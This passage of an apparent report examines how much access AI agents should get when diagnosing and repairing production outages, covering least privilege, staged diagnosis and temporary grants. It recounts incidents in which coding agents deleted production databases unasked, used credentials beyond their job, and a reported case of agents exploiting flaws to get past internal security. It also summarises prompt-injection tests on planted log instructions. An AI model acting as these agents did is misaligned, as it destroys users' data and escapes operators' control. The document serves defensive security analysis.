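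Kiro's agent has a fixed set of permissions that lets it change very little but read dozens of accounts. The shop's four kinds of query would similarly combine narrow write access with broad read access. They would open 160 of the 200 readable sources counted earlier, leaving out only the source code of the 40 services.

The shop's engineer used only 47 of the 160 sources: the metrics for all 40 services, the logs of two, a trace that passed through four and the configuration history of one. Of the 120 sources other than metrics, which are more detailed, the engineer used 7, or about 6%.

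Agents in Cloud-OpsBench also read only a small part of what they could access. Codex, which collected the most complete evidence, made about 12 tool calls per case on OnlineBoutique and 17 on TrainTicket, equal to 2% and 1% of the saved responses. These percentages overstate how much excess access the agents had, because several responses often contain the same fact.

A fixed set of interfaces can replace logins and write access, but it limits what an agent sees only if each query is designed to do so. An agent that can write any query against the telemetry store can retrieve every record in it. Most of EviRCA's tools return summaries or measurements, and only one returns original log lines, in small samples. A company could similarly let its agent compare error rates across all services but withhold the full text of the logs until there is a reason to read them.

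Such limits can remove useful evidence, and the network faults that never reached EviRCA's summaries may be an example. A company could test the limits on its own past incidents by withholding a source and checking which diagnoses fail. Log text is probably the hardest case, because models rely on it to identify the type of fault, but it may also contain passwords, customers' data and messages written by an attacker.

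## The risks of broad read access

An agent that can only read can still cause damage, though the case for giving it read access to a whole company assumes that the damage would be small. It may pass on private data, find a credential and use it to act, or follow instructions that an outsider has written into a log or a ticket.

### Private data in the diagnosis

The logs of the shop's address lookup service probably contain customers' home addresses. When the agent reads an entry, the text becomes part of the model's input, so if another company hosts the model, that company receives the address too. The agent may also quote the entry in its diagnosis on the ticket, which more employees can usually open than a production log.

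Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that a read-only default limits what an agent can change but not what it can disclose, since anything it reads may appear in its output. Requiring a person to approve the agent's later actions does not solve this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies for a person to approve. The person controls the reply, but the agent may still disclose the records through another permitted route. An engineer can reverse a mistaken change to a setting but cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's address.

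### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's page *Jer Crane* dates the loss of its production database to 24 April 2026. The founder's account is Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the company that hosted the database, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together they give this order of events:

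1. Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a test environment separate from production.
2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
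4. The token also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent used it to send a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands.
5. Railway's system deleted the volume immediately. It held the production data and the backups that Railway stores in the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent Saturday helping rental businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. Railway later recovered all the data. It also keeps offsite backups for disasters, and Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

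When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation is plausible but weak evidence, because a model composes such explanations afterwards. The agent also quoted a standing instruction not to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice, and that companies have to enforce limits in the API and its tokens.

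Anthropic had already seen the model behave similarly. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's warning about "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal pilot use. The American Bazaar describes one case in which the model used someone else's GitHub token and another in which it used a Slack token to reach systems it was not supposed to use.

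### Which limit would have prevented the deletion?

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. According to Abdelwahab, users could limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but the setup process did not make the choice clear and Crane's token covered the whole account.

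A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But if Crane needed to manage the domains of production services, the token had to work in production. None of these narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, would allow changing a domain but block deleting a volume. For that job, only limiting which operations the token allowed would certainly have prevented the deletion.

| Limit | Effect on the deletion | Likely result |
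|---|---|---|
| Token that can only change domains | Blocks it | The staging problem remains for someone to fix |
| Token stored where the agent cannot read it | Blocks it, unless the agent finds another token | The staging problem remains for someone to fix |
| 48-hour delay before deletion | Allows the request | A short outage, after which Crane cancels the deletion |
| Backups outside the volume | Allows it | A longer outage and the loss of data since the last backup |

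Only the second limit restricts what the agent can read. With the delay, nobody has to foresee which file or token the agent will find, and nothing that a diagnosis might need is hidden. Railway already delayed deletions made from its dashboard and has since extended the delay to those made through its API. But a delay cannot protect private data, and it helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time.

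### Permissions and effective authority

Nobody at PocketOS meant to let the agent delete the production database, so a list of its intended permissions would not have revealed the danger. An agent's effective authority is everything it can cause, whether or not anyone meant to allow it. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) credit the distinction between permission and authority to Mark Miller's thesis and propose formal definitions of both in *Permission and Authority Revisited*.

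Security researcher Alan Karp gives an example in *Permity* (Nicol, 2026), a mailing-list discussion. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that contains a website's home page, but the server sends the file's contents to visitors who request the page. Visitors therefore have the authority to see the contents without permission to read the file. Someone who checked only the permissions might think the file was a safe place for secrets.

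An administrator can estimate an agent's effective authority as follows:

1. List the permissions granted to the agent.
2. Add every credential that those permissions let it read, and everything those credentials allow.
3. Add whatever other services will do at the agent's request.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with the longer list until nothing new appears.

Jarmak recommends a similar inventory and warns that it must include services that can issue new credentials. At PocketOS, the second step alone would have revealed the danger, because the agent could read the file containing the token, and the token covered the whole account. OpenAI also recommends finding the "maximum completed effect", the most serious result an agent can produce before someone else has to make a decision. In this case it was at least the loss of the production database, since one request could delete it.

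Broad read access makes the agent more likely to come across a credential. Suppose that each readable source at the shop independently has a 1% chance of containing a working one. There would be a 26% chance that an agent with 30 sources could find at least one, and an 80% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰) with the 160 sources opened by the shop's four kinds of query. In practice, secrets are more common in configuration files than in metrics, so the risk depends on which sources the agent can read as well as how many.

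An agent's tools may be able to read more than the agent can. Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to other programs. A user may approve what looks like a narrow request, but the program that carries it out often runs with all of the user's file permissions. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports 150 confirmed cases in which a tool could return the contents of a file outside its proper scope. For example, one tool for managing code could expose files outside the project. The researchers tested candidates that already looked suspicious, so the figure does not show how common the problem is.

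### Hostile text in logs and tickets

Error messages often quote the input that caused the error, so a customer of the shop can put text into its logs without access to its systems. An agent that reads those logs may mistake the text for an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is hard to prevent because a model receives its instructions and its evidence together, and the evidence is supposed to influence what the model does. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) lists the same risk for tickets and runbooks (written procedures for handling incidents).

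*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on cloud records containing 32 planted instructions, with five trials each. Some agents were told they could investigate and fix problems, while others were told to investigate but not fix anything. The test software intercepted every command, so nothing was harmed.

| Model | Followed the planted instruction, fixes allowed | Followed it, investigation only |
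|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Telling the agent only to investigate helped every model that had followed planted instructions, but it did not protect Llama reliably. The planted text had some effect even on Sonnet 4.6 when it could make fixes. Sonnet flagged the text in 72% of trials, but in 19% it ran some other command that Shah classed as dangerous. It ran no such commands on harmless records. An agent can also do damage without an attacker if it treats old repair notes as instructions. Llama ran dangerous commands on 44% of the harmless records, some of which described repairs already completed.

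Microsoft's filter flagged one of the 32 planted instructions and Google's flagged none, although both flagged the same instructions once Shah removed the surrounding log format. The models tested are from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better.

Specialised filtering looks more promising. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which misleading telemetry led agents to compromise the systems they managed. Software that cleaned the telemetry according to its structure blocked the attacks without reducing the agents' normal performance.

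Shah notes that an agent limited to reading cannot carry out a planted command. It could still be misled into blaming the wrong service or copying private data into its report. Some protection must therefore cover what the agent reads and where it can send the results.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits the damage from prompt injection without relying on anyone to detect it. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision may have at most two of these properties:

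- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs a way to instruct the agent, data worth taking, and a way to get that data out. If a job requires all three conditions, Meta asks for human approval or another reliable check.

Incident response tends to combine all three. An agent handling the shop's outage would read log entries containing text typed by customers, have access to private production data, and change the tax service's settings so that orders could go through. Even if it didn't make the repair, it might message an outside supplier.

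The shop could remove any one of the three properties, but each choice would make the work harder. Without untrusted text, the agent would lose tickets and most log messages, which models often need to identify the type of fault. Without sensitive systems or data, it would have to work in a test copy, which may not reproduce the fault. Without outside effects, it could still read all the evidence, but a person would have to make the repair. The last choice is probably best for diagnosis and resembles how Amazon's Kiro team uses its agent.

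Meta also allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another during a session if switching breaks the attacker's route. The same condition would apply to a request for write access. Meta acknowledges that people may approve warnings without reading them.

The rule would probably not have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Neither account mentions hostile text, so the agent seems to have had only the second and third properties. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can reach and change production systems, provided the company filters out untrusted data. Meta states that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it should supplement least privilege, not replace it.

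### What a diagnosis loses when data is hidden

Companies can also limit what an agent reads without blocking access to whole systems, but each of the usual methods may hide the evidence of some kind of fault.

| Method | Example at the shop | Fault it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Software replaces customers' addresses with placeholders | One unusual address makes address lookup crash |
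| Secrets kept out of readable places | A separate service holds the database password | Two services use different passwords |
| Aggregate queries | The agent sees failed orders per minute, not each order | Only orders with a particular discount fail |
| Data-specific roles | The agent can read tax logs but not customer records | A damaged customer record causes the error |

Redaction interferes less with diagnosis if the software always replaces the same value with the same placeholder. The agent could then see that 40 failures involved one address without seeing the address itself. It might still miss that the address contained a character the program could not handle. Redaction software can also overlook private data, especially in logs, which *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* describes as often unstructured and uneven across components.

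Withholding secrets is probably the restriction that hinders an investigation least. OpenAI recommends storing credentials in a separate manager that issues short-lived tokens and keeps their use outside the agent's context. An agent investigating a credential mismatch could use a tool that reports whether two credentials match and when they expire, without revealing either one. Huang and colleagues found that in all 150 of their cases, restricting a tool to the files it needed stopped the leak while a legitimate operation still worked. However, they tested known operations, and the files an open-ended investigation will need are harder to predict.

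Aggregate queries also give some protection against hostile text, because a count of errors contains no instructions for the agent to follow. They protect privacy less well when groups are small, because a count of failed orders from one street at 14:07 may identify a customer. The shop could refuse to return counts below ten, but the agent would then miss rare faults.

Data-specific roles divide read access by sensitivity as well as by system, which would split up the single permission to "read the database" that Noyan criticised. But somebody has to classify the data first, and a mistake could expose private records or hide a log needed to find the cause of an incident.

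### Agents that see too little

Hiding too much from an agent can also lead to damage, because the agent may act on incomplete information. Jarmak cites one practitioner who, summarizing a year of agent deployments, reported that agents with very narrow permissions made decisions from partial information, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences. This is one person's account, without figures for how often either problem occurred.

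Some access settings could let an agent change a running service without being able to see whether the change worked. For example, Railway lets administrators mark an environment as restricted, which prevents other members from viewing its variables, logs, metrics and configuration. According to Abdelwahab, those members can still trigger a deployment by uploading new code.

Engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a production system partly because Claude Code lacked a file listing the infrastructure that already existed. He was using the agent to set up a new website on infrastructure he already used for another site, and Tom's Hardware reports that Claude had advised against combining them. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and destroys servers, networks and databases. Terraform tracks what already exists in a state file, which Grigorev had forgotten to upload. Fortune (2026)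 traces the confusion to the setup of a new laptop.

Without the state file, Terraform treated the existing system as absent and created duplicates. Grigorev then had the agent clean them up. He writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he did not notice the agent unpack an archive and replace the current state file with an older one. He let the agent run Terraform's destroy command because he thought it would delete only the duplicates. The command deleted the production database, the network and the servers.

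An up-to-date state file could have prevented both the duplicates and the mistaken deletion. But no access rule had hidden the file, and the agent could do so much damage only because it also had broad write access. The case therefore supports giving agents accurate information about a system before they change it, but it is weak evidence for broad read access.

The agent at PocketOS said it had not checked which environment the volume belonged to, so more visibility would have helped only if the agent had used it.

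Jarmak proposes setting read access and write access independently. An agent investigating a failed release could read the service's configuration, logs, health and current version without being able to change any of them. It could also check when the last backup succeeded, but no credential it could obtain would let it delete a backup.

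## Separating diagnosis from repair

An agent with only read access can find a fault and recommend a repair, but someone else has to carry it out. Staged diagnosis is meant to automate the repair while keeping the protection of a read-only investigation. It splits the work into phases with separate permissions and allows changes only after the agent has gathered evidence.

### One fault from symptom to repair

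Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, describe a staged system made up of four agents:

- The Observer keeps track of possible causes and decides what to do next. It cannot run commands.
- The Probe runs read-only commands for the Observer, such as listing programs or fetching logs.
- The Executor makes changes. A filter lets through only commands that match one of 47 patterns on an allow-list, and AOI logs every action.
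- The Compressor condenses the output of the Probe and the Executor. The Observer sees only this condensed version.

In one of the tests, a hotel booking application stops working. Kubernetes supplies disk space to the application's databases according to a template called a storage class. The researchers deleted the template and redeployed the application, and AOI handled the failure as follows:

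1. The Observer asked for a list of the application's programs. The Probe found the databases waiting to start and most other programs crashing.
2. The Observer suspected the storage. The Probe found that the databases' claims, which are requests for disk space, were still pending because the storage class did not exist.
3. The Observer told the Executor to create the storage class again.
4. It then told the Executor to delete the pending claims and restart every program, so that the databases would request their disks afresh.
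5. The Probe confirmed that all 12 programs were running.

The whole job took 19 minutes. Misreading the evidence during the first two steps could not have damaged the application, because the Probe had no way to change it.

The protection is weaker from the third step on. The Observer, a language model, decides when the evidence is sufficient, and AOI's main loop does not independently check that decision. The Executor also restarted at least one healthy program, so the repair was broader than the fault. Deleting the pending claims did no harm because they had no disks yet, but deleting a claim in use could have destroyed a database. A filter that matches command patterns may not be able to distinguish these two cases.

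### How much the separation contributed

Yang, Chen and colleagues tested AOI on 86 tasks from AIOpsLab, a benchmark in which agents work on live test applications. They compared it with the benchmark's basic agent and with STRATUS, an earlier system that also uses several specialised agents. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Type of task | Basic agent | STRATUS | AOI |
|---|---|---|---|
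| Detect a fault (32 tasks) | 25.0% | 78.1% | 90.6% |
| Locate it (28) | 9.5% | 25.0% | 32.1% |
| Identify its cause (13) | 7.7% | 15.4% | 38.5% |
| Repair it (13) | 7.7% | 23.1% | 53.8% |
| All tasks (86) | 14.7% | 43.0% | 58.1% |

With Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, AOI solved 66.3% of the tasks in at least one of five runs, and STRATUS solved 41.9%. In a single run, AOI solved 38.6% on average and STRATUS solved 22.1%. The single-run averages are a better guide to real incidents, because a company can't repeat an outage and keep the best result.

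Yang, Chen and colleagues credit the separation for these gains. They argue that the Observer can explore freely because its mistakes change nothing, and that the Executor avoids the damage they saw STRATUS cause by attempting repairs too early. They do not report how often STRATUS caused such damage.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. AOI also has the Compressor and a memory that combines summaries of earlier rounds with the details of the latest one. Either could help an agent keep track of a long investigation. The paper's only ablation varies the Observer's training and the advice in its prompt, and every version keeps the read-only Probe and the separate Executor. Giving the Probe write access and changing nothing else would show much more clearly what the separation contributes.

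Of the 86 tasks, 73 required no repair, so better memory, rather than the separation of diagnosis from repair, could account for much of the overall gain. On the 13 repair tasks, AOI succeeded at seven and STRATUS at three. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in the basic agent without separation, repaired ten. On the 13 separate tasks that required identifying the cause, it succeeded at only two. For repair, a stronger model may therefore matter more than a safer design.

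Dividing the work also has a drawback. The researchers trained the Observer on successful investigations, which raised its detection rate on unfamiliar tasks from 65.5% to 90.9%. The repair success rate stayed at 14.3%, because the Executor writes the repair commands and had received no training.

### Undoing a failed repair

STRATUS instead protects the system by returning it to a safe state if a repair fails, according to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on reliability. The agent can then try another repair without interference from the failed one. On two benchmarks, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents.

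*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested STRATUS alongside two general coding agents on 90 problems in live applications, with causes that range from wrong settings to failing disks. An agent submits a diagnosis and then attempts a repair, and it can run any Kubernetes command from the start. The last column below is the rate of successful repair minus the rate at which the agent got both the diagnosis and the repair right.

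| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Repair despite a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 14.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 10.4% |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 23.7% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 13.0% |

With Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS had the highest repair rate even though its diagnoses were less accurate than those of the coding agents. Clark and colleagues attribute this to its ability to undo and retry. It made an average of 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.88 after a correct one. Sometimes an agent recognised a familiar symptom and fixed the fault without understanding why the remedy worked. In other cases the fault persisted after a repair, and the agent revised its diagnosis as a result.

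These results are a problem for a rule that forbids changes until the diagnosis is right. About 30% of STRATUS's successful repairs with Sonnet 4.6 followed a wrong diagnosis, so a perfect check of the diagnosis would have blocked or at least delayed them. A check based on the agent's own confidence might have let them through, but it would also have let harmful repairs through.

In SREGym, agents with unrestricted access also tended to investigate first, running about 19 to 28 read commands before their first change. The benchmark encourages this order by asking for a diagnosis before the repair, but the agents' behavior suggests that enforced separation would mainly restrain the occasional agent that acts too soon.

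Undoing repairs also has limits. When the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances to the applications, the repair rate of STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 61.1%, while Claude Code's hardly changed. An agent also needs to know what it has already done. *UndoBench* (2026) tests what happens when a change succeeds but its confirmation gets lost. Resending the request duplicated the change in 512 of 960 trials, which in a wire transfer would mean paying twice. A unique key on each request prevented the duplicates, but only in the three workflows where the receiving server checked the keys.

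### Tying each change to a reported incident

In SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues built the boundary between diagnosis and repair into the tools instead of dividing the work among agents. Each agent has 19 tools. Ten only read, one records the agent's findings and one restarts a program. The other seven can make larger changes, such as rolling back a release, editing a setting or patching the code. An agent may use these seven only if it names an incident it has already reported.

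Software between the agent and the applications checks the target of every change and limits the number of changes per turn. It also records any attempt at a forbidden operation, such as reading a protected secret. The agent must report what it is trying to fix before it can make a change, but the report does not have to be correct, so submitting one doesn't establish that the agent has understood the fault.

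The main runs tested this arrangement with about 60 overlapping faults within an hour, each lasting between four and twelve minutes. None of the agents attempted a forbidden operation. However, one design running on GPT-5.6 Luna took 34.9% of its actions outside the services that the incident could have affected, while several other agents took no such actions.

No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. A fixed-rule script that uses no language model had the highest repair rate and came second overall with a score of 33.5, behind the best agent's 41.3.

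The agents that acted regularly usually chose a faulty service but applied a remedy that did not fix it, so missing permissions do not seem to have been the main obstacle. In one run, Claude Code identified the service with a faulty release, but it tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the policy software rejected before it rolled the release back. By then, the fault had only two minutes left to run, and the repair came too late to count.

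Staying mostly within scope did not make an agent harmless either. One design running on Kimi K2.5 took only 1.5% of its actions out of scope, but users had about 50% more failed or slow requests than with no agent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same design slightly reduced the number of such requests. The researchers made only one such run per application, so part of the difference may be chance.

The researchers also chose inexpensive models and left little time for repairs. One agent repaired 0.6% of faults in the main runs. In shorter runs, where the researchers introduced only five faults and left each one active until the end, the same agent repaired half. With ten faults, it repaired 18.3%. The shorter runs differed in other ways too, but time and workload probably explain much of the improvement.

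### Diagnostic steps that change the system

Strictly separating reading from changing can limit diagnosis, because investigators also learn by making changes. In SREGym, roughly 30% of Codex's write commands either started a temporary container to test network connections or opened a direct connection to a service. Those commands were part of the diagnosis, but a read-only role such as AOI's Probe probably couldn't run them.

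At 14:20, the shop's engineer switched the tax service to a stored table of rates. The change got orders moving again and also supported the theory that address lookup was causing the delay. If orders had kept failing, the engineer would have had to look for another cause.

Some of these steps are much safer than others, so a company could sort them by how easily an agent can undo them and how much else they affect. Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, classifies repair actions by what it takes to recover from them:

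- Restartable actions are safe to repeat if they fail partway, such as restarting a program.
- Reversible actions have a defined opposite, such as adding two servers and then removing them.
- Compensatable actions need a planned follow-up, such as diverting traffic away from a service and later restoring it.
- Irreversible actions, such as deleting a database table, have no remedy. Bindschaedler's system blocks them unless an operator authorises them separately.

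Even a reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it, so it also matters how many services it affects. Bindschaedler found in records from Alibaba that restarting one service affected a median of 8 services. In the worst 1% of cases it affected at least 59, and the maximum was 177. The services affected by a restart change with traffic and new releases, so a list of services that are safe to restart can quickly go out of date.

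The table applies both measures to four steps that an agent might have taken at the shop.

| Diagnostic step | What it could reveal | Can the agent undo it? | What else it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a temporary test container | Whether tax can reach address lookup | Yes, by deleting the container | Very little |
| Record more detail in address lookup's log | How long requests wait for a connection | The setting, but not the exposure of any private data it recorded | Disk space and speed on that machine |
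| Restart address lookup | Whether the fault clears after a fresh start | No, because the contents of memory are lost | Tax, pricing and checkout |
| Send some requests to a second copy | Whether the fault is confined to one machine | Usually, by sending them back | Customers served by either copy |

Extra logging on one service for a few minutes is usually harmless, but heavy logging can contribute to an outage. During the Bluesky outage, writing a flood of error messages to disk helped bring the servers down. An agent that increases logging on a struggling service should therefore have limits on how long the extra logging runs and how much it writes.

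A restart is restartable in Bindschaedler's sense, but it can destroy evidence an investigator needs. It would have cleared the database locks that Pinto's agent was looking for. A restart can also make a fault appear fixed. Clark and colleagues note that a program that only restarted services could pass 8 of 18 repair problems in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, by clearing the alert without correcting the defect. At the shop, a restart would have emptied the queue briefly, but address lookup would then have loaded the same wrong connection limit and slowed down again.

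Moving traffic is easy to reverse, but it can have the widest effects. In August 2026, GitHub tried to move traffic away from a failing data centre and overloaded the second location as well. An agent could first send 1% of requests to the other copy of the service, which would often be enough for a test and would put far fewer customers at risk.

It seems reasonable to let a diagnosing agent start test containers and briefly increase logging on one service, but to treat restarts and large traffic shifts as repairs. If a restart is the only useful test left, the agent could first save a copy of the program's memory, though that copy may contain private data.

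Bindschaedler built a system that enforces such limits. Agents can propose only seven actions, including restarting services, diverting traffic, adding capacity and restoring an earlier configuration. Ordinary software uses recent traces to work out which services a repair is allowed to involve, and rejects any plan that goes beyond them. It also requires the agent to divert traffic from heavily used services before restarting them. When it rejects a plan, it returns the reason, and the agent can revise the plan up to three times.

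In simulations, restricting agents in this way reduced the rate of harm they caused from 77% to 4%. On live test applications, the rate was 90% for unrestricted agents and zero for restricted ones. The agents used GPT-4, so current models would probably do less harm without restrictions. The system also assumes the telemetry is accurate and complete, and its seven actions can't fix a faulty line of code. But it checks the target and likely reach of a change, which an allow-list of command patterns may not do.

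### The AWS outage of December 2025

How much a repair should be allowed to change was also at issue in a disputed outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* summarises a Financial Times investigation in which several anonymous employees blamed the coding tool Kiro for a 13-hour outage. In their account, Kiro was working autonomously when it ran into a problem and decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, one of the newspaper's sources said engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervention.

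Amazon disputes this account. It attributes the disruption to user error, in the form of a misconfigured role, and says it could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon also says the event was very small, affecting only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It denies that a second outage reported by the newspaper took place.

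The two explanations are compatible because the employees explain why Kiro tried to delete the environment, while Amazon explains why the attempt succeeded, without addressing Kiro's decision. If the role was an over-grant, giving the agent more access than its job required, a narrower role would have prevented the outage whatever the agent had decided.

Staged diagnosis would have helped only partly. An agent with read-only credentials could not have deleted anything while investigating. But once it had settled on a repair, the outcome would have depended on whether the Executor's list allowed the deletion. AOI also repaired the hotel application by deleting and recreating things, and there it was the right remedy. An allow-list would need to distinguish an unused storage claim from a live environment customers depend on.

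Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, uses the outage to argue that companies usually authorise individual operations, but the harm comes from the outcome of many operations together. Each operation may look reasonable, and a person may approve dozens of them without seeing their combined effect. An Executor that checks commands one at a time has the same weakness.

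Bindschaedler's system partly avoids this because an agent has to submit its whole plan, including the services involved and what to do if a step fails. A reviewer could reject "delete the environment, then rebuild it" before the agent deletes anything. Amazon responded by adding safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

### Agents as first responders

The authority an agent needs for repairs also depends on when people join the response. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) calls the on-call rota an "admission of defeat" and complains that the way teams operate software has barely changed, even though agents now write most of the code. He wants agents to receive the alerts, investigate them and fix what they can. They would wake a person only for a novel problem, and would hand over the evidence they had collected. Tane has founded a company based on this idea.

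Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some teams to follow Tane's advice and agrees that agents will resolve many incidents, but he worries about the complex ones they can't. Tane assumes that the agents will then call for help. Hochstein thinks they may attempt several repairs first and make the situation worse. The people who join later would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done, perhaps while the agents were still making changes.

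Hochstein's argument rests partly on how unpredictable agents can be. He cites an OpenAI talk about agents that used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security while pursuing their goals. A colleague who did this would seem unreasonable, and Hochstein expects models to become harder to predict as they become more capable.

Some evidence supports Tane's side. The best agents in SREGym repaired more than three quarters of the faults, using models that are no longer the strongest available. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* also describes agents already in production at companies. One of them, XiHe, assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time to find the root cause by 25.8%. But the survey cautions that every such report comes from the company that built the agent. Faster diagnosis is also a better argument for giving agents read access than for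 letting them make repairs on their own.

The weakest part of Tane's proposal is probably the assumption that an agent will recognise when it needs help, since an agent that is confident in a wrong theory has no reason to call anyone. Clark and colleagues found that agents settled on the first plausible anomaly, even when they had already seen evidence of the real cause. In one problem, a disk returned occasional read errors. In every run, STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application's own error handling, and neither suggested checking the disk.

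The benchmark includes 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks had not covered, such as failing hardware and self-sustaining overloads. These problems are closer to the incidents Hochstein has in mind than the simpler faults that make up most of the benchmark. The three strongest combinations of agent and model both diagnosed and repaired the fault in only 15% to 28% of runs on these problems.

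Undoing failed repairs answers part of his objection. If an agent reverses each failed attempt before trying the next, the people who take over face roughly the original problem. This works less well when a repair has sent messages, lost data or overloaded another service. It may also fail when several faults overlap, because the restored state may no longer be safe.

A company could let agents respond first but limit their repair attempts. The agent would investigate with read access and make perhaps two reversible repairs, each confined to one service. If neither worked, it would undo them and call an engineer, with a list of what it had tried. The company would have to enforce the limit through the agent's credentials, since an agent still pursuing a diagnosis may ignore an instruction to stop.

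Separate credentials for diagnosis and repair would be useful even if they don't improve the agent's success rate. An engineer could revoke the repair credential immediately to prevent further changes, and still let the agent search the logs and answer questions. With a single credential, stopping the repairs would also mean losing the agent's help with the investigation.

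## Granting more access during an investigation

The five-step argument is strongest against a list of permissions that nobody may change once the work has begun. If an agent can request more access as it works, which is called escalation, it can start with a small list and still find a cause that nobody foresaw. The list can start small because it isn't fixed in advance, as in the example where the shop opened 30 sources and then 30 more. Whether escalation succeeds depends on how well people or software answer the requests and on what the agent does when a request is denied.

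### Temporary grants, human approval and break-glass access

Software can handle many access requests without a person. A just-in-time grant is a permission that a program issues when the agent needs it and withdraws soon afterwards. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes, under a maximum that still applies if someone later changes the agent's role. A permission that expires automatically is called a lease.

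The shop could write a rule that lets the agent read the configuration history of any service that appears in the trace of a failed order. Because the rule doesn't name a specific service, an administrator could write it months before an outage. Once the trace had led the agent to the address lookup service, the agent would be able to read that service's history, but no other service's, for 15 minutes.

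Changes to production need stricter checks. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe a design in which the agent never holds a credential that can change anything:

1. The agent proposes one specific change, such as opening one port on a firewall to a given range of addresses.
2. A separate system checks the proposal against company policy and signs a certificate for it.
3. Just before the change, a program called the broker checks that the request matches the certificate, that nobody has revoked or already used it, and that the firewall is still in the state the certificate assumed.
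4. The broker creates a short-lived credential for that one change, makes the change itself and records the result.

The broker blocked every request in 1,000 simulated cases of each of nine kinds of attack or fault. It typically added 28 milliseconds to a change in Kubernetes and 137 milliseconds to one in Amazon's cloud, which hardly matters in an outage. The third step may cause more trouble. With the strictest setting, the broker rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload because something had changed in the background, and systems change faster than usual when they are failing. He and Yu also acknowledge that the broker doesn't check whether an approved change is wise, and that agents can't repair anything while the broker is down.

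Break-glass access is emergency access outside the normal rules, for cases like a failed broker. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025), a white paper from a data security company, criticises the common practice of keeping a few powerful accounts permanently active for emergencies. It favours accounts that can only request temporary access. Several people must approve the request, the access ends automatically, and the security team gets an immediate alert.

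He and Yu reserve break-glass access for people and keep its credentials where agents can't reach them. A break-glass password in a file an agent could read would create the same danger as at PocketOS, but with a far more powerful account. If the shop's broker failed, an engineer could use break-glass access to restore the connection limit by hand, based on the agent's diagnosis.

| Method | Who decides | Use at the shop | Main weakness |
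|---|---|---|---|
| Just-in-time grant | Software, under a rule written earlier | Read one service's configuration history | A careless rule grants too much every time |
| Human approval | The engineer on call | Restart a service | The engineer may be slow or inattentive |
| Break-glass access | Several people, for a person to use | Restore a setting when the broker is down | Broad access in a hurry |

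### Elastic least privilege

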